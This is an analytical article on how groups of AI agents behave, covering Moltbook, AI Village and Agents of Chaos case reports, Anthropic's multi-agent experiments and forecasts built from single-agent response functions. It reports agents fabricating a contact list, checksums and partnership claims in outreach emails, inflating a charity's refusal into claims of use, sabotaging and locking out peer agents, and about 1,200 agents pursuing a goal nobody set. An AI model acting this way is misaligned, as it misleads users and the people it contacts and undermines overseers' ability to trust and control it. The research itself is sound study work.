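The number of agents per page on the wiki had a heavy tail, meaning that a few pages attracted far more agents than most. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that created a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a page by choosing a random line from the list of the 100 latest edits. They took no account of a page's subject or how many others had used it. Even so, 8.4% of pages attracted at least ten agents, compared with 9.7% on the real wiki, and 0.5% attracted at least 40, compared with 0.7%. Each edit put a page back at the top of the list, where the next agent was more likely to find it, so a few pages became crowded even though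 no agent preferred them.

The 1/t pattern needs even less explanation, because it can appear without any loss of attention. If a thread gains one comment every half-hour, it grows by 11% as it goes from 9 comments to 10 five hours after the post, but by only 1% as it goes from 99 to 100 after 50 hours. Its percentage growth falls roughly as 1/t. Attention does fade on Moltbook, since most threads soon fall silent and the measured exponent is somewhat steeper than −1. But a similar exponent on Twitter is little reason to think that people and agents lose interest in the same way.

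After adjusting for size, De Marzo and colleagues found the same inverse relationship between the depth and width of conversations on Moltbook as others had found on Reddit and Twitter. A standard model of branching conversations produces this relationship when depth and width both grow as the square root of the number of comments. On Moltbook, depth hardly grows, and width grows almost in proportion to the number of comments. Depth times width is roughly proportional to the number of comments in both cases, so the relationship can't be used to distinguish a developing conversation from many separate replies.

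Some of the similarity may come from the software, because Moltbook copied Reddit's design. Both sites can rank posts by votes and show the top posts to everyone, which concentrates attention whether the readers are people or programs.

Researchers also can't measure run-to-run variation directly, because Moltbook happened only once and they can't restart it in January to see whether Crustafarianism appears again. They can compare months, and posts from February to August lost attention along nearly the same curve. Someone could therefore have predicted how many of August's posts would hold attention for days, but not which ones. Measuring the gap between individual and group behaviour would require testing the agents alone with their owners' actual prompts, which are mostly private.

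## Case reports: teams of agents given real tools and tasks

Researchers who run a small team of agents can record what each agent reads before it writes something, which outsiders can't see on Moltbook. With that record, they can sometimes trace a mistake from the agent that made it to the agents that repeated it. Unlike the agents in simulated businesses, these teams email real people and use ordinary websites, so their mistakes also have real effects.

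A report on one episode can show that something happens and by what steps, but not how often. Tekofsky calls such events "existence proofs" in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. If a false belief wastes a team's week, we know this can happen, but it might happen to one team in three or one in a thousand. We also can't use a single episode to separate run-to-run variation from a gap between individual and group behaviour, because we don't know how a second run would have gone.

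### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village is a project by AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do. Between April and December 2025, AI Digest gave 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies 16 goals, including raising money for charity, running a chess tournament and reducing global poverty. Each agent had its own computer, a Google account, and access to the internet and a shared group chat.

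In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. By June the team consisted of OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. It was mainly o3's job to find a venue, and it had already invented a budget and a phone. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes what happened next:

1. o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people, which did not exist, and told Sonnet to look it up.
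2. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file. It made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story.
3. All four agents searched for the missing contacts for four days, although several people in the chat repeatedly told them that the list had never existed.
4. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet's version also had three venues, and o3 eventually added some media outlets.
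5. The agents gave up and accepted that there had never been a list.

The agents ran for two hours a day at the time, so the search used up most or all of four days' work. Tekofsky estimates that each agent lost more than eight hours. The event still took place on June 18, with 23 guests.

The order of these steps is more certain than the dates. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, places the agents' mention of the list about a week earlier. It also describes o3 reporting checksums, which are codes calculated from a file's contents, for files that were not there.

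According to Tekofsky, o3 often made up plausible data when it couldn't find real data, and then forgot that it was fake. This looks like learned imitation, since people who organise events usually have a mailing list. Sonnet's mistake was closer to local optimisation. It did what it thought o3 wanted, and the empty file then looked like evidence of a real list. The agents saved the list to their memories, so an agent could start a new session with the list already in its context. The project's director told them that one of them had probably hallucinated it and "then you all recorded it to your memory".

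In the theory of information cascades, one good public signal can stop people from following the crowd. Here the agents kept searching after several people gave the right answer, which suggests that they were repeating a belief rather than weighing the evidence for it. But they also had some reason to ignore visitors, because other people in the same chat had been asking them to look at cat pictures and write emails about budgies.

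A false claim does not always beat a true one, and not everything an agent shares spreads to the others. During the same project, Gemini made artwork that was much better than what the team used. It emailed one picture to all the other agents, and they ignored it. AI Digest does not know why only some information enters the group's memory. Perhaps the list spread because it gave the agents something to do, but two examples are too few to tell.

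AI Digest suspects that the search for a venue would have gone better with a Claude model in charge. AI Digest eventually removed o3 from the Village for repeatedly spreading false information, and by the end of 2025 GPT-5.2 had not shown the same problem. Newer models may therefore no longer make this particular mistake, but reports on them also show errors spreading the same way, through a confident message and then through saved notes.

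### Notes that outlast the facts

By 2026 the Village had grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how their memory works. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its notes. When the notes get too long, it writes a summary and works from that. This process tends to keep conclusions and drop doubts and reasons, so "I couldn't find the file, but I only checked one folder" might become "the file is missing".

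Old notes can mislead other agents as well as their author. GPT-5.4, one of the Village's agents, wrote that staleness "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later". In one incident, agents spent a day looking for a document that one or more of them had hallucinated. When people told them it did not exist, they took the correction as gaslighting, because they treated accurate logs of their search and discussions as evidence that the document existed.

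Agents can also exaggerate a note as they reuse it. Agents working to reduce poverty built a website that checks which benefits a person can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic refusal. The agents treated the reply as "social proof" that the site was useful and saved a reminder to mention it in future pitches. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the site to check eligibility for more than 100 million people.

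In August 2026 a missing message caused similar trouble. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a blog post by floomf2653, reconstructs the episode from the Village's time-stamped recordings. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on a prediction website, and Claude Opus 4.5 was passing messages between it and the site's users. One user demanded that Opus 4.6 send all its money to the lender. Opus 4.5 passed the demand to Opus 4.6 and a second user. Opus 4.6 refused, but Opus 4.5 never told the second user about the refusal.

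The next morning Opus 4.5 reread that conversation, did not recognise its own messages and suspected that someone had impersonated it. GLM-5.2, whose job was to look after the agents' well-being, had already decided that the users were running a pressure campaign, and it took the supposed impersonation as further evidence. By then, Opus 4.6 had added a line to its memory about ignoring all pressure over the loan, and it refused to repay.

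The recordings are good evidence for the order of events. The blogger's view that GLM-5.2 helped change Opus 4.6's position on the loan is plausible but harder to check. The agents' suspicion had some basis, since someone had broken into Opus 4.6's account the day before.

### Loops and mistaken identity

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents on OpenClaw, the harness that most Moltbook agents use. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, their own files and a shared chat server. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in February trying to make them fail. Most of the paper is about what people could get the agents to do, but a few cases show agents affecting one another.

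In one test, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept going for about an hour, then shut down the scheduled jobs that had kept the exchange running. By then they had given themselves a project, designing rules for how agents should coordinate, and Flux had set up a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had set to work separately found one another and pursued a shared goal that nobody had given them.

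Shapira and colleagues designed the test with Ash and Flux because the two agents had apparently already got stuck in an endless exchange, which alarmed their owner so much that he shut Flux down. The researchers later found that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. Without the full record, a case report would have made this look like a clear example of two agents trapped in a loop.

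Flux also mistook itself for somebody else, much as Opus 4.5 did over the loan. The chat software labelled Flux's earlier messages with its user ID, and Flux read them as messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its own source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash worked out what was wrong but did not step in, and Flux resolved the confusion on its own after about six minutes. A test of Flux in a private conversation could hardly have revealed this problem, because it arises only in a channel where an agent receives its own messages back alongside everyone else's.

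### Agents that correct one another

Agents can also use the same channels to correct each other. A researcher separately asked two of the Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug noticed the difference and warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira agreed and announced that it would stop complying with such requests. Nobody had asked them to compare their responses. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might well have complied with a later request.

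Doug also taught Mira to download research papers. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's computer had no browser and the website blocked automated downloads. Mira tried each suggestion and reported exactly what went wrong, until Doug suggested another address that worked. Unlike in the search for the mailing list, the agents got information from outside the conversation with each attempt.

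The best-documented correction comes from the AI Village, where it followed months in which agents accepted another agent's false reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro often clicked in the wrong place and then reported a fault in the software. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, describe Claude agents that gradually came to believe these reports and stopped attempting tasks they could have done. They call themselves enthusiasts and do not present their account as rigorous, but Tekofsky also reports that Gemini's claims made other agents doubt their own computers.

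By June 2026 Gemini believed that a hostile adversary was blocking its internet connection. On June 22 the Village's staff asked the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* describes how they persuaded Gemini to run some ordinary tests before changing any security settings. A test download worked, and a trial run of a software installation finished without network errors. Gemini then withdrew its theory. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, this took nine minutes, and the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later.

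It helped that the belief was easy to test, since one successful download shows that a connection works. A belief in a mailing list that never existed is harder to disprove, because failed searches don't rule the list out. The staff's request probably mattered too, as Gemini had been stuck for weeks before it. The episode therefore shows that agents can correct one another when someone asks them to, but not that they usually will.

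Fifteen agents joined the rescue, and several typed on Gemini's computer at the same time, so their keystrokes ran together into commands that made no sense. Afterwards, Gemini accepted the Village's goals again but was no better at achieving them than before. It still blamed its misclicks on bugs, though no longer on an adversary.

### Whether a team does better than separate agents

To tell whether interaction helps on balance, we need to compare interacting agents with agents that work alone, which stories of harm and rescue don't do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports one such comparison from August, in which agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects so that people could fix them. In the coordinating group, 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's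 findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Anthropic assigned each independent agent a part of the code to search. The last two rows of the table are calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| | Coordinating group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, assigned area only | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

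The group found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents but used about four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many per token. Roughly half of its findings were outside the main directories where the independent agents had to look. Inside those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. The group's rate there may be a little better than the table suggests, because it spent some of its tokens searching elsewhere.

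Much of the group's lead could therefore come from being free to search anywhere, which does not require a forum. A fairer test would give 45 agents the same freedom without letting them talk to each other. Still, the agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods also found mostly different flaws. Only 12 were on both lists, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Someone who wanted to find as many flaws as possible would use both methods.

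AI Digest gave a few of the Village's goals to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole Village. However, sharing information helped in a contest to win as many video games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without a shared chat, the agents stuck with whichever game they had tried first.

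These results suggest that talking helps most when agents can search separately and pass on what works. Anthropic's other experiments tested groups that had to combine what they knew or share something scarce. In one, four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups using the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, and tended to settle on what everyone already believed, as had happened on the mailing list. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

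In another experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. This is an example of local optimisation, since making more requests helps one agent but blocks the system when they all do it.

Copies of one model can also interfere with one another without competing. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them each created a separate version of the code and named it "mvp-game-loop". They chose the name independently, but made the same choice because they had the same training and nearly the same context.

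Anthropic also gave three agents the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. A report on a single run could have accurately described either conflict or a truce, but Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, so it could measure how common each ending was.

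### Which episodes get written up

Most case reports have no such count, and their writers choose the interesting cases. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page lists articles about the unpaid loan, Gemini's own account of selling T-shirts, monthly "highlights" and a piece about agents that trained their own leader into "a barking simpleton". None of the listed titles suggests a report of routine work in which nothing unusual happened.

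If a team of agents has five strange days in a year and its operators write an article about each, readers see the same five articles they would see if the team had run for only five days and all of them had been strange. The articles are accurate in both cases, but readers can't tell from them how many ordinary days there were. Successes are selected in the same way, since operators are more likely to write about curing a paranoid agent in nine minutes than about an agent that was never paranoid.

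Shapira and colleagues looked for failures, so they naturally found many. They also describe five cases where the agents did not fail or something else unexpected happened, but they say they did not record every unsuccessful attempt to make agents fail. They do not estimate how often agents fail.

Reports of uneventful runs are rare, and they depend on what the writer counts as an incident. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that the Village's agents did not turn to desperate strategies when given impossible goals, and that none stepped out of bounds while working on global poverty. Yet according to Tekofsky, during that goal and a later one, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships or users. These emails may not be a desperate strategy, but a charity that received one might still consider it an incident.

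Complete records make it possible to count how often agents do something. Tekofsky and colleagues searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700, where an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. The search would have missed an agent that invented a mailing list and believed it was real. AI Digest now offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying the Village's data, including the days that nobody has written about.

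## Forecasting studies: when group behaviour can be predicted from single agents

Researchers have forecast the behaviour of some groups of agents quite accurately before running them, although case reports make such groups look erratic. They measure one agent's response function by describing a social situation to it, such as "3 of the 10 accounts you follow have shared this post", and asking many times for a decision. They repeat this for every situation that might arise, then calculate what a group of such agents would do. The calculation doesn't use a language model, so redoing it for other groups takes little compute.

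Flint and colleagues used this method to predict which word a large group would settle on, and De Marzo and colleagues used it to estimate how large a group could be and still agree. In both studies, any agent could meet or see any other. On a social network, one agent may follow three accounts and another a hundred, so a response function measured in one kind of group may not fit both agents.

### Sharing posts on three networks

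In November 2026 Baumann and Starnini tested forecasts for networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They used four political posts: "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun".

At the start of each run, a few randomly chosen agents shared a post. Whenever more of an agent's contacts had shared it, the software showed the agent the post and the number of contacts who supported it, and the agent answered yes or no to sharing it. The prompt described the agent as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. Agents that declined could share the post later, but no agent could undo a share. Agents had no memory of their earlier decisions.

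Two of the networks linked agents at random, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. The third had hubs; most of its agents had three to five contacts, but the best-connected had 155.

To measure the response function f(m, k), the researchers asked the model 200 times what it would do if m of its k contacts had shared. They covered 147 values of k, which took about two million queries per post. Since an agent gets a new chance to share each time m rises, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

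F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Suppose an agent agrees to share 10% of the time when one contact has shared, 30% when two have and 60% when three have. If it is asked once after each contact shares, the probability that it has agreed by the third time is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 75%.

The next step uses mean-field theory. Let x be the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared, and s the share of agents that start the cascade. Then

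x = s + (1 − s) Σₖ wₖ A(k, x)

where wₖ is the fraction of links that lead to an agent with k contacts. A(k, x) is the chance that such an agent shares if each of its other contacts has shared with probability x. A computer starts with x = 0 and repeats the calculation until x stops changing. The table gives the forecast tipping points, meaning the share of agents that must start a cascade for it to reach half the network.

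| Post | Agent shares when 1 of its 3 contacts has | Tipping point, average of 2 contacts | Tipping point, average of 5 contacts | Tipping point, network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | 2% | above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

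The researchers then ran the full simulations, with a live model making every decision. On the network with an average of five contacts, the tipping points ranged from 5.9% to 20.6%, almost exactly as forecast. On the network with hubs they ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, slightly higher than forecast.

Much of this accuracy was to be expected, because the agents in the simulation got the same prompts as in the measurement and remembered nothing. Drawing a random yes or no from f(m, k) should therefore work as well as asking the model. The forecasts failed badly when the researchers left something out of the measurement, and that result is more informative.

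### Why a fraction is not enough

The model shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but 20% to 94% of the time when 20 of 100 had. Suppose 900 agents have 10 contacts each, 100 agents have 100 contacts each, and every agent gets one chance to share after a fifth of its contacts have done so. On average, at most 9 of the agents with 10 contacts would share, along with 20 to 94 of those with 100. A forecaster who tested only agents with 10 contacts would predict at most 10 sharers among all 1,000 agents, while one who tested only agents with 100 contacts would predict 200 to 940.

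A forecast that averages over all kinds of agent can still be wrong. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the response functions for every number of contacts in the network with hubs, agents with ten or more contacts accounted for 94% of the average, although they were 11% of the population. These agents share a post after a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared it, so in the forecast, cascades took off when 1% of agents or fewer started them. Weighting the average by the number of agents of each kind reduced the typical error in cascade size from 14 percentage points to 9 across all posts and networks.

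The forecast erred in the opposite direction for the gun post on the sparsest network. Agents shared this post 82% of the time when one of their three contacts had shared it, but the average sharing rate when one-third of contacts had shared was only 45%. The forecast therefore missed a cascade that reached most of the network.

A condition that Duncan Watts published in 2002 helps explain why this post spread so easily. A cascade can grow from a tiny start if each new sharer leads, on average, to more than one further sharer:

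Σₖ wₖ (k − 1) f(1, k) > 1

The factor is k − 1 because one of the agent's k contacts is the one who passed the post to it. If everyone had three contacts, each new sharer of the gun post would lead to 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 more, and the cascade would grow. For the police post, the figure would be 2 × 0.23 = 0.46, and the cascade would die out. On the actual sparse network, where some agents have only one contact and can't pass the post on, the figure was 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. Since 0.79 is close to 1, a small group of starting agents was enough to tip the network.

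A forecast that leaves out how many contacts each agent has will be too high for some posts and too low for others, so no single correction can fix it. The error disappears only when all agents have the same number of contacts. Errors in measuring how agents respond matter most near a tipping point, where a small difference in response can decide whether a post reaches a few agents or most of them.

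### Conventions on networks

The network can also change the result even when each agent's response function stays the same. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the response functions that Flint and colleagues had measured for the naming game to simulate up to 100,000 agents with fixed contacts. The same word still won most runs on every network in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

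GPT-4o produced both exceptions. When its agents could meet anyone, they nearly always settled on "she" rather than "he". When each agent had only four fixed contacts, the group settled on "he" in 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with 100,000. An agent that keeps meeting the same few partners builds a different memory from one that meets strangers, so it uses different parts of the same response function.

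The network also affected how easily a committed minority could overturn a convention. On a network with hubs, the minority typically had to make up 35% of the population if its members had few contacts, 16% if they were placed at random and 3% if they occupied the hubs. These forecasts could help someone decide which agents to protect first, though the researchers did not check them against live models on the same networks.

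### Forecasting discussions

Unlike agents that share posts, which see only a count, agents in a discussion read one another's arguments. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) recorded over 10,000 simulated groups, most with 32 agents. Each group considered a maths problem with two possible answers or a political statement that agents could support or oppose. Over eight rounds the agents exchanged short messages with their contacts and reconsidered their answers. The software labelled some contacts friendly and others unfriendly.

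The researchers' forecasting model leaves out the text of the messages and records each opinion as +1 or −1. Its update rule can be written as

P(agent i chooses +1) = σ(a × Fᵢ + b × Uᵢ + gᵢ)

Fᵢ and Uᵢ are the sums of the latest opinions of the agent's friendly and unfriendly contacts. gᵢ is the agent's own leaning, which the researchers estimated from its character description and the question. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the total into a probability. Physicists use a similar rule for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours.

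The weight a ranged from 0.99 to 3.03 across models and question types, so friendly contacts pulled agents strongly towards their opinion. The weight b ranged from −0.47 to 0.73 and was usually positive, so even unfriendly contacts tended to pull agents slightly towards their opinion. This helps explain why groups agreed more often than they split into two lasting camps.

Unlike Baumann and Starnini, El and colleagues estimated their weights from changes of opinion inside groups, so they had to run some groups before they could forecast others. They then tested the rule on new questions and networks. The table shows its accuracy, giving equal weight to agents that change their minds and agents that don't. On this measure, guessing and predicting that nobody ever changes both score 50%.

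| Test on new questions | Next round | Whole discussion, from initial opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Four small models, new random networks | 75–86% | 61–77% |
| GPT-4o mini, three new types of network | 85–98% | 60–89% |
| 32 agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80–82% | 67–70% |

The last row is encouraging because it covers larger groups, a mixture of models and a more recent leading model. But the rule was considerably less accurate when it had to predict a whole discussion. For Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, it scored 60.8%, barely above the 60.5% for a method that ignored which agents were connected.

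The rule also made too many individual agents switch back and forth. These errors largely cancelled out in the group results. For example, the forecast shares of groups that kept their majority, reversed it or ended up split were off by only about three percentage points on average for maths and five for politics. It was much harder to predict which of these results a particular group would reach. When the researchers ran the same agents, question and network four times, the results frequently differed, and a forecast can describe this variation but can't remove it.

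### A forecast that failed

El and colleagues found that groups tended to move towards the right answer in maths, and suggested that agents with the right answer are more persuasive. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, reanalysed their data, found no clear difference in persuasiveness for any of the four models, and attributed the tendency to the agents' own leanings. Two explanations can fit the same discussions, and both may give good forecasts.

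Fukushima also registered a forecast before running any groups, which is a stronger test than fitting a rule afterwards. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B and judged whether claims about climate change were true. After 31,824 queries to single agents, Fukushima calculated that a group of 32 could not settle on the wrong answer if its members read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the 31 other agents' messages.

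The forecast failed. Across 1,414 runs, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started with the correct answer, it won in only 28% to 45% of runs.

The calculation used accurate estimates of each message's effect but the wrong initial leanings for the agents. Before agents read any messages, their average leaning corresponded to about a 72% chance of a correct answer on the claims used in the measurement, but to between 54% and 63% on the four claims in the group experiment. All four claims were false, and messages that supported a claim swayed this model more than messages that denied it, so the agents' weaker leaning towards the truth was not enough to offset the supporting messages. With the correct leanings, Fukushima's calculation reproduced the main results.

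When the false claims were rewritten to state the opposite, the agents agreed with the new claims too, so they ended up correct. A developer who tested only true claims could conclude that these groups find the truth, when they tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

Forecasts worked much better for a second small model, Qwen3 8B, when Fukushima measured its response to each claim separately. They were right about the type of result in 15 of 16 conditions, and the tipping points were off by an average of four percentage points. Fukushima recalculated these forecasts after the group runs, using an updated procedure but no group results. This test was less strict than the failed one, but it suggests that the main problem was using a measurement from one claim to forecast results for another.

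### Forecasting what happens when a group grows

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, asked whether something that works in a small group will still work in a large one. They divide the total effect E in a group of size N into separate routes by which information can reach an agent:

E(N) = Σⱼ qⱼ(N) Δⱼ(N) + interactions

For each route j, q is how often the information reaches a decision and Δ is how much it changes that decision. Researchers can often work out q from the software and measure Δ by questioning single agents.

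A simulation of gossip shows why how agents respond to information and how often it reaches them need separate measurements. The agents were simple programs, and any agent that was cheated told four others chosen at random. When the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%, and punishment for cheating almost disappeared. With a public record, the share stayed at about 93%. The agents responded to information in the same way in both versions, but gossip rarely reached the right agent in a large population.

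Gossip should stop working at a population proportional to the number of agents each report reaches multiplied by how long the report lasts, so doubling either should double that population. This rule held when agents could remember unlimited reports, but the first version of the test, which limited each agent's memory to 20 reports, did not confirm it. In a separate test with language models, gossip led to ten punishments in a group of 8 but did not affect any of 945 decisions in a group of 64.

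A single agent's response to complaints about a partner depended on how the prompt presented them. When the prompt gave only the number of complaints, agents responded to that number but not detectably to the stated population size. When the prompt also gave the complaints as a percentage, agents did respond to population size. Adding a percentage could therefore make a complaint system less effective in a large group.

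Wu and Xiao recorded some forecasts before running the tests. One model's response to population size was within 20 percentage points of their forecast. They expected another model to ignore population size, but it failed every criterion they had set because it reacted sharply once the percentage passed a certain level. For a published model of agents with limited memory, they correctly predicted the shape of the result but put the point of change at less than half the actual population size. Their method gives no overall forecast when several routes interact in unknown ways.

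Researchers also can't easily tell whether an agent's response function will stay the same as its group grows. De Marzo and colleagues found that the pull of the majority usually weakened in larger groups. But *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three other models in groups of 20 to 500 and found that this pull generally stayed stable or grew slightly. Developers would be safer measuring the response at the group size they plan to use.

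### Testing for structure beyond the members

A group may contain patterns that nobody would notice by watching its members one at a time. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduces a test for such patterns. In its experiment, ten agents each propose a number, and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many of them there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

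If the target total is 100 and every agent says 8, the sum is too low. If every agent then says 12, the sum is too high, and the group can keep swinging between the two. To hit the target, some agents need to adjust differently from others.

One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error and Xₖ is agent k's guess. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. S is positive when the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess provides separately. For example, suppose two people toss coins and win if the coins match. Seeing only one coin doesn't help predict whether they will win, but seeing both is enough to know the result.

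Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, and the typical S was above zero with all three types of prompt. The evidence is strong across all the groups but weak for any single group, since only about 3.5% of them individually passed a test that 5% should pass by chance. Telling agents to think about what others might do made their guesses fit together more closely, but did not significantly change how often groups succeeded.

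It may still be possible to forecast a group from single agents when S is positive. Someone who knows the rule for winning the coin game can calculate the result for every pair of tosses. Similarly, a researcher who measured how one agent responds to "too high" and "too low" could simulate ten of them and might reproduce the group's pattern. A positive S shows that looking at members separately can miss something, but it does not measure whether their response functions contain enough information to predict the group.

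### How quickly the measurements multiply

The most accurate forecasts so far are for agents with very limited choices. Baumann and Starnini's agents ran on one small model, answered yes or no and had no memory. Even so, an agent with up to 155 contacts can face 12,090 combinations of contact count and share count. With up to 1,000 contacts, there would be about 500,000 combinations, and querying the model 200 times for each would take 100 million queries per post.

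Memory makes the number grow much faster. In the naming game with two words, an agent that remembers its last H encounters can have

(4^(H+1) − 1) / 3

different memories, because each encounter has four possible combinations of words. The table shows how this number grows, along with two other examples.

| What the agent has in its context | Possible situations |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 encounters, 2 possible words | 1,365 |
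| Up to 10 encounters, 2 possible words | 1.4 million |
| Up to 20 encounters, 2 possible words | 1.5 trillion |
| Up to 5 encounters, 10 possible words | 10 billion |
| 5 messages, each making one of 20 arguments | 3.2 million |

Real messages have far more than 20 possible contents, and small changes in wording can alter a committee's decision. Baumann and Starnini's formula for repeated chances to share also treats each decision as independent, which makes it less reliable for agents with memory. An agent that remembers saying no three times might keep saying no to be consistent, or it might give in.

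Tools add a different problem. Najarro and colleagues describe agents that write new tools and leave them for others to use and combine. The set of possible actions then grows during the run, so nobody can list all the situations beforehand.

Predicting how a group of different models will behave requires measuring how each responds to the others. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents classify short texts, then showed one agent the other's conflicting answer and explanation. Google's Gemma 27B gave the same answer every time for 99.95% of the texts in a sarcasm test, yet it was the model most easily persuaded to change its answer. Someone who had only tested it alone could easily have expected it to keep its answers when another agent disagreed.

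How easily a model was influenced also depended on which model it was paired with. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B was 17% to 79% less open to influence from other models than from its own copies, depending on the task, while Llama 70B was 13% to 27% more open to influence from other models. Seven models make 49 combinations of speaker and listener, counting copies of the same model. But the listener made more difference than the speaker, so testing each model with a few others might give a reasonable first estimate.

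Researchers don't have to measure every situation if a simple rule describes most of them. El and colleagues' rule doesn't use the content of the messages, but it still predicts many changes of opinion. Fukushima reduced tens of thousands of answers to a few numbers, and the forecast failed because one of them did not hold for new claims. Baumann and Starnini suggest starting with a simple response function, comparing its forecast with a full simulation, and adding details such as memory or personality until the two match. This requires running some groups, but it shows which details matter.

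A good response function can also go out of date. Wu and Xiao found that one commercial model, given no information about its partner, shared its money about 60% of the time in one test and 93% a few days later, although the model's name was the same. The direction of most effects was more stable. For example, a bad report about a partner still made the model less generous towards that partner.
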